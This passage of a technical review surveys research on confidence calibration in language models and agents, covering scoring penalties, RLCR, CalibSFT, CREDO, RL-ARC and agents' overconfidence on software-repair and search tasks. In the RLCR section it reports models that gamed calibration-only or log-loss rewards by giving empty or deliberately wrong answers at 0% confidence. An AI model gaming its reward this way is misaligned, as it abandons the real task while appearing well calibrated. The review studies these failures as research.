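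Much of the remaining difference depends on the kind of question. On a mathematics problem, the model can check a result, try another method and notice when two attempts disagree, which gives it evidence about whether its answer is right. On SimpleQA, a model that never learned a name has nothing to check its answer against. In Zeng's results, AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter models rose from 0.695 to 0.928 on AIME but stayed near 0.61 on SimpleQA.

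The results on length conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues cut chains short, whereas Mei and colleagues raised the effort setting. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as chains got longer, up to the point where a reasoning model would stop by itself. When they made models continue past that point by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain, calibration did not reliably improve further. Mei's SimpleQA result is consistent with this, since with extra effort the models found few new facts and became surer of their errors.

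It is still unclear whether greater reasoning effort improves discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on hard factual questions. A seven-point rise in o3-mini's confidence in its wrong answers would not worsen a monitor's ranking of its answers if its confidence in right answers rose by more. The calibration errors reported by Mei and colleagues cannot settle this, and none of the models in these studies is newer than about spring 2025.

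## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Most reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess earns 1 if it is right. Reward models that give hedged answers lower scores strengthen the incentive to guess, but it would exist without them.

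### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks create the same incentive. They examined ten popular ones, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims. Because developers want their models to do well on these tests, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the tests are scored, and expect little from adding another hallucination benchmark.

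Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - k(1-p)$ from answering. This is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. (The printed paper gives 2 for the middle case, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two thirds.)

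Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is right 95% of the time on 60 of them and can only guess on the other 40, with a 25% chance of being right on each.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score if it answers everything | Expected score if it says "I don't know" to the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 34 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −32 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −230 | 30 |

The first row is ordinary grading, and it is the only one in which guessing wins.

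Several national exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions for each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise the model cannot know how confident it should be before it answers. Stating the threshold also lets a tester ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right is high enough. This would test calibration without asking the model for a probability, but Kalai and colleagues did not try it on any model.

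### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

Two of the same researchers, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved in 2024 that a calibrated language model must sometimes state falsehoods, which seems to limit all such efforts. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts that no pattern helps to predict, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

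The share of facts that appear only once in the training text estimates how much that text has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a sample appeared once, roughly a fifth of the next facts drawn will be new. A base model that writes about birthdays as often as real text does will have to invent dates for new people, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person.

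The 2024 theorem assumes that the model receives no prompt and cannot say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues remove both restrictions in the 2025 paper but still assume error-free training text. They also use "calibrated" in a special sense. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives more than some small probability, taken together, appear as often in its output as in its training text. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and would fail this test only because it does not write like its training text.

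The theorem therefore limits base models that imitate text. A model can still guess a birthday and report a confidence of 1 in 365, which would be calibrated in the sense that matters to a monitor.

### RLCR: a reward for the answer and the number

A penalty with one threshold teaches a model whether to answer, but a monitor usually needs a number. The reward that Leng and colleagues tried could not teach one, because it always favoured an extreme value. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a proper scoring rule instead. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

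$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer scores 1 if the model stated 100% confidence and 0.84 if it stated 60%. A wrong answer scores -1 at 100%, -0.36 at 60% and 0 at 0%.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is largest when the reported confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, so honest reporting is best. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

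The second property is easy to lose. Earlier researchers had trained models on calibration alone, which amounts to dropping the first $z$ from the reward. The best expected reward is then $-p(1-p)$. This is zero for an answer that is certainly right, but also for a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence, and the wrong answer is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

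### Why log loss is a worse choice

The log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and pretraining owes its good calibration to it. But if it replaces the Brier score in RLCR, the best expected reward becomes $p - H(p)$, where

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

is the entropy of the outcome. The table gives the best expected reward at different success probabilities.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR (correctness and Brier score) | Correctness and log loss |
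|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With the log loss, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it has the higher expected reward on these questions.

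Giving correctness more weight reduces this problem, but no fixed weight removes it, because the log loss has no upper limit. With a weight of 5 instead of 1, a deliberately wrong answer still scores better than a real attempt on questions where the chance of success is below about 2%. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a weight of 1 is enough to remove the problem.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five numbered options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with 0% confidence. After training with the log loss, the model gave that answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%. Training with the Brier score gave an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

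The failure did not appear on real questions. A model trained with the log loss on HotpotQA, the question set described below, reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. The toy prompt had pointed the model to the loophole, while the HotpotQA prompt asked only for an answer. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model finds the loophole depends on the data and the model's size, which is a reason to prefer a reward without one.

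### Results on familiar tasks

The main experiments start from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. For each training question, the model writes 32 replies, and training makes the replies with above-average reward more likely. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with unrelated ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of these questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The other version trained on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

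They compared RLCR with the same training under the plain right-or-wrong reward. They also trained a second model of the same size as a classifier that reads a finished answer and predicts whether it is right. In the table, "other tasks" means six question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
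|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: the same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
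| Mathematics: the same, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

After training on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward, the model claimed near certainty on every question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore equaled its error rate, 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

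On mathematics, the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did, but it required running a second model. RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analysis of possible errors. AUROC rose to 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08. But accuracy on other tasks dropped to 43.8%, because the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for it. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

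The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. When they told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to add an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR may mostly teach a model to report information it already had. Researchers trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether answers were correct, using either the RLCR model's text, with the stated confidence removed, or the text of a model trained on right-or-wrong reward. The 7-billion-parameter classifiers did about equally well with either text, and only the smaller ones, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did better with the RLCR text. The evidence about correctness was therefore already in the ordinary solutions, and RLCR's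 analysis made it easier for the smaller classifiers to use.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

ECE averages 0.21 on the other tasks but varies widely among them. The next table gives the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model's results on each task. The last column is again the score for always stating the average accuracy as the confidence.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score at constant confidence |
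|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The model was still far too confident on SimpleQA, and far too unconfident on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 91%, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so most of that 0.30 error must be underconfidence. This is the hard-easy effect again, because the model had learned a range of confidence that suited HotpotQA and adjusted it too little for tasks that were much harder or easier. Its confidence beat a constant only on TriviaQA. The constant is a demanding baseline, though, because it uses the model's accuracy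 on each task, which nobody knows in advance for a new task.

Discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, transferred better, with AUROC averaging 0.68 across the six tasks against 0.58 for the classifier. The ranking matters more here than the level of confidence, because rescaling can correct the level but not the ranking.

Damani and colleagues also used a check that requires no answer key. They sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence the model gave to each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar tasks they exceeded 100%, though by less than the sums after ordinary training, so the model could still be fairly sure of two contradictory answers.

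RLCR also lowered ECE on two other models. On OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but always reporting 61% confidence would have given the same Brier score of 0.24. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Stated values that crowd together

The weaker result on Qwen3-8B fits a problem that two groups described in 2026. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics training problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and the models gave wrong answers nearly the same few high confidence values as right ones.

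Qwen3-8B's ECE fell during RLCR training, but the model still used only a few distinct confidence values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Reinforcement learning has trouble undoing this because it learns only from what the model happens to write. For a model choosing among a few confidence values, the push on each value is

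$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the logit of value $i$, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states it, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all the values. If the model almost never states a value, training barely changes that value's logit, however high its expected reward.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and it states 95% confidence in 98 replies out of 100 and 40% in the other two. Counting only the Brier term, the expected reward is −0.5425 for stating 95% and −0.24 for stating 40%. The push towards 40% is the difference in reward multiplied by the probabilities of the two statements, 0.3025 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.006. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.3025 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.076, nearly 13 times as large.

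Wang and colleagues conclude that RLCR only shifts probability among a few favoured values and doesn't teach the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own benchmark results suggest that it does so to some extent, since AUROC over eight mathematics sets rose from 0.72 for the starting model to 0.82 after RLCR.

Damani and colleagues, by contrast, reported confidences spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 on HotpotQA. They trained a base model on questions with missing paragraphs, which gave it a visible reason for doubt, whereas Wang and colleagues used mathematics to train a finished reasoning model that already tended to state high confidence. These differences may explain the contrasting results, but this is a guess, since nobody has varied the starting model and the task separately. If correct, it would also explain why RLCR worked less well on Qwen3-8B in Damani's tests.

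### CalibSFT: spreading the values first

If reinforcement learning cannot find the missing values, fine-tuning can put them there beforehand. CalibSFT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. Sample 50 replies to each training question and grade them. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 or 0).
2. Draw the same number of replies for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never.
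3. Fine-tune the model to write the target confidence after every reply, but to imitate the reasoning only of right ones, so that it doesn't learn to reproduce its mistakes.

If the model solves a question 30 times out of 50, its right answers get a confidence target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, the true success rate, but the different targets teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In their earlier work on CalibratedMath, Lin and colleagues matched only the average success rate, giving every answer in a group of questions the same label.

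After this stage, training can continue with any of the existing rewards. Wang and colleagues tested five of them, including RLCR, on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of general questions, all with Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, general | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
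| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Fine-tuning alone matched RLCR's calibration error on mathematics, but on the general questions its AUROC fell below that of the starting model. Combining fine-tuning with RLCR worked best. Each of the other four rewards also lowered ECE, but by very different amounts. On mathematics, CoCA lowered it from 0.200 to 0.185 and C3RL from 0.281 to 0.144.

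Despite the gains, the model still does poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Its average Brier score on the general questions was 0.311 after RLCR alone and 0.232 with CalibSFT, while a model that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

With RLCR after CalibSFT, a finer confidence scale also lowered ECE on mathematics, from 0.159 when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high" to 0.086 when it could state any whole percentage. On Gemma4-E2B, CalibSFT cut the average ECE over six test sets from 0.234 to 0.125.

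### CREDO: reading the confidence without sampling it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that writing confidence as text is itself a source of error. The model samples the number like any other text, so it can give the same answer 90% confidence in one reply and 30% in another. If the answer is right 60% of the time and the model states each value half the time, its average confidence of 60% is correct. But its expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.24 it would get by always stating 60%. The difference of 0.09 equals the variance of the stated number.

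A model can avoid this penalty by always stating the same value after the same reasoning. They found that, in practice, models use the same few values everywhere. To measure this, they computed $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of replies that state the value $v$. A model that used ten values equally often would score 10. The untrained base model scored in single digits, as did models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR and DCPO, a method that rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately.

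Their method, CREDO, leaves out the written number. Two reserved tokens, H and L, stand for high and low, and the confidence is the probability of H as a share of the two:

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

This number, $c$, can take any value between 0 and 1, is always the same for the same text, and is a smooth function of the network's parameters. Training can therefore reduce the squared gap between $c$ and a target directly, as in fine-tuning, without waiting for the model to produce a better value by chance. As in CalibSFT, the target mixes the result of the reply with the average result of all replies to that question.

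CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers. When training the model to answer, it gives more weight to replies whose outcome was far from the confidence, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success.

Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than the methods they compared against, on both mathematics and programming. They made the comparison fairer by also scoring those methods with the average of the confidence numbers a model might have written, which removes the sampling noise.

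CREDO's confidence resembles P(True), except that training has given the two tokens their meaning. Both depend on token probabilities, so a developer would have to compute the number and show it to users.

### RL-ARC: a second number for the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model write two confidences instead of one: $c_r$ for its reasoning and $c_a$ for its answer. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$, which discourages the model from being sure of an answer whose reasoning it doubts. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to $c_r^2$.

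They trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematics sets and six others.

| Model and reward | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, right-or-wrong | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
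| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, right-or-wrong | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

The improvement over RLCR is larger on the other tasks than on mathematics, and part of it may have a dull explanation. The extra penalty makes the reward no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have the same weight $\lambda$ and the model chooses both numbers to maximise its expected reward, the best answer confidence is

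$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

which is always below $p$ unless the model is certain. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a 60% chance of being right, the model should state about 54%. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so a reward that pulls every number down will lower ECE there whether or not the model judges its reasoning any better. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC on other tasks was 0.54 with both rewards. On Qwen3-8B it did rise, from 0.66 to 0.69, so the second number probably has some value of its own.

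The table is also relevant to RLCR's main promise, that calibration doesn't reduce accuracy. The proof applies to a model that reaches the best possible reward, but real training stops short of that. In Lee and Lee's runs, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 with the Llama model. Wang and colleagues found no drop with Qwen3-8B. The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model and the training recipe.

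### Small models, checkable answers

None of the models trained in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may do better, since the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size in earlier comparisons. But they may also find loopholes in a reward more quickly, and nobody has shown how RLCR or its successors behave at a hundred times this scale.

The training also needs a grader that can determine whether each answer is right. Such graders exist for mathematics, short factual questions and programs with tests, but not for a page of medical advice or a task that takes an agent hours, where the model would have to predict whether the whole attempt will fail. Abstention rewards also need a grader, and they teach the model less about its confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and half a point for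 "I don't know", which is the Kalai scheme with a threshold of 50%, rescaled. When they then made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, because the reward had only taught it whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%.

None of this is evidence that a deployed frontier model has had such training. Three of the four researchers behind *Why Language Models Hallucinate* work at OpenAI, but they propose new scoring for benchmarks and do not say that OpenAI trains its models with error penalties. Several of CREDO's developers work in Alibaba's Qwen unit, which makes most of the models used in these experiments, but their affiliation shows only that people at a large developer are working on the problem. Outside tests cannot settle the question either. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude models' calibration error fell by more than their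 accuracy rose. Calibration rewards would produce that pattern, but other changes in training could too.

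## Confidence of agents on long tasks

A model that answers an exam question is judged on one answer, but an agent that repairs software can go wrong at any of dozens of steps. It reads the error report, searches the code, edits files and runs commands, and at the end the tests pass or fail. The agent's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tests passing.

Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. A search engine may return a misleading page, a web service may fail, or the user may have left out a detail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example of a request for a shirt with no colour or size. An agent that is unsure because many shirts look suitable should choose carefully, while one that is unsure because it cannot know what the user wants should ask. A single confidence score does not distinguish between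 these two kinds of uncertainty.

Matsnev's prompt asks the agent for two numbers at every step, its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request. If the doubt is too high, the agent must ask the user a question. In one test, Matsnev deliberately gave incomplete instructions for half of a set of simulated household tasks. The F1 score for the agent's questions was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, on average over five models. This score combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that it asked.

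### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $s$ regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is then $s^n$.

| Number of steps | Success if each step is 99% reliable | Success if each step is 97% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 30 | 74% | 40% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |

If an agent believes it is 99% reliable at each step but is actually 97% reliable, it is overconfident by 2 percentage points on a single step and by 39 points on a 50-step task.

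The independence assumption rarely holds. Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, and if they repaired half of their mistakes in the last row, success would rise from 22% to 47%. Mistakes also cause other mistakes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an early wrong choice of tool can ruin the steps that follow and still leave the agent sure of its result.

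Failures also cluster in particular tasks. If every step were 100% reliable in half the tasks and 94% reliable in the other half, the average reliability per step would still be 97%, but 52% of the 50-step tasks would succeed. An agent's average reliability per step is therefore a poor guide to its chance of completing a given task. To estimate that chance, the agent has to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

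A monitor can use an agent's confidence before a task to decide whether to start it, during the task to decide whether to stop it, and afterwards to decide whether to accept the result.

### Before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. They switched off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. Overconfidence fell as general ability rose among the Claude models, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

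In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. It saw the results of its earlier contracts before each decision. It earned a dollar if it accepted a task and solved it, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that always correctly predicted which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

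By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and earned roughly nothing. Even the models that learned from experience still predicted an average success rate above 50%.

The successful models hardly improved at ranking tasks, and Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the extra profit to accepting fewer contracts. But declining contracts at random would earn nothing, so these models must already have had some ability to identify the tasks they would fail, but had been too confident to use it. The models' decisions were reasonable, if somewhat cautious, given the probabilities they stated, so the main error was in the probabilities.

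### During and after the work

Barkan's group then gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although the group had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing the work than after the first step.

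The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised AUROC at first. It also climbed, though more slowly, on tasks they failed, which later undid the gain. Reasoning models did no better than other models, unlike in most of the question-answering comparisons above.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and another copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run the tests, estimated the chance of success. The table gives each model's average estimate and AUROC at each stage. Some of the averages in the first and sixth rows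 are the sum of the success rate and the reported overconfidence.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex: estimate | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: estimate | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
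| After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |

The estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. They were also nearly useless for choosing which patches to check, since every AUROC in the table is between 0.49 and 0.64. These AUROCs are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For the estimates made after the work, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5.

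For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the one made after it. None of the differences is significant by itself, but the pattern is surprising because the later estimate uses more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the task's difficulty. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success before starting because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

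Confidence fell during the work by about as much on successful runs as on failing ones, so a drop in confidence was not a good warning of failure. The two groups' average confidence levels stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly more on the successful runs, by 0.46 compared with 0.38.

The models' doubt partway through the work lowered their calibration error even though it was uninformative. GPT-5.2-Codex had an ECE of 0.19 three quarters of the way through, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same ECE at the halfway point. Without recalibration, both models had a higher ECE before and after the work. Judging by ECE alone would therefore favor the estimates from the middle of the run, although their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

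Asking several models did not help much either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Looking for bugs, or rescaling

For the sixth row of the table, the researchers changed the prompt. They told the reviewer to look for bugs and then estimate the chance of success, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. In one case, a one-line patch failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after following the data further and finding that a later function would drop the new field.

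The new prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Lower estimates reduce ECE whenever most patches fail, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones.

| Average fall in the estimate | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
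|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered all confidence estimates equally, and simple rescaling worked better. Two-parameter Platt scaling reduced the ordinary reviewer's ECE to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues describe no separate set of tasks for fitting the two parameters, so 0.01 is probably too optimistic, but it is far below 0.30. For the other two models, the search for bugs seems to have provided information that rescaling could not, though neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

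Rescaling does not make the estimates more useful for sorting patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates have an AUROC of only 0.58, so calibrated probabilities for its patches would nearly all lie close to 35%. A monitor could tell from them that the patches need checking, but could learn little about which to check first. Always stating each model's success rate would give a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The best scores from any of the prompts or combinations of estimates were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

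### Search agents and the last step

Results are more hopeful for agents that search the web, but only at the very end of the task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on two sets of questions whose answers are hard to find online and on part of Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search and open pages up to 80 times and stated their confidence at every step.

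Halfway through the tasks, the agents' average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46. At the end, average confidence was 65% and ECE was 0.34. Each ECE equals the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

Discrimination improved far more. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a task, below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the end. Neither token probabilities nor classifiers that combined five signals did better than stated confidence.

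Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction, in which an agent follows one clue for several steps, then abandons it and tries another. On the English search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence stated before a switch refers to a path that the agent then leaves. Before the last switch, the correlation between stated confidence and the final result stayed below 0.15, and over the next five steps it rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. But this doesn't give a monitor an early signal, because nobody knows during the run which switch will be the last.

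The agents' final confidence was good enough to help decide when to start again. In one method, an agent starts again whenever it finishes with less than 90% confidence, and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. In another, the agent pauses to reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80% during the run. For a similar number of steps, starting again was more accurate with both models on all three question sets.

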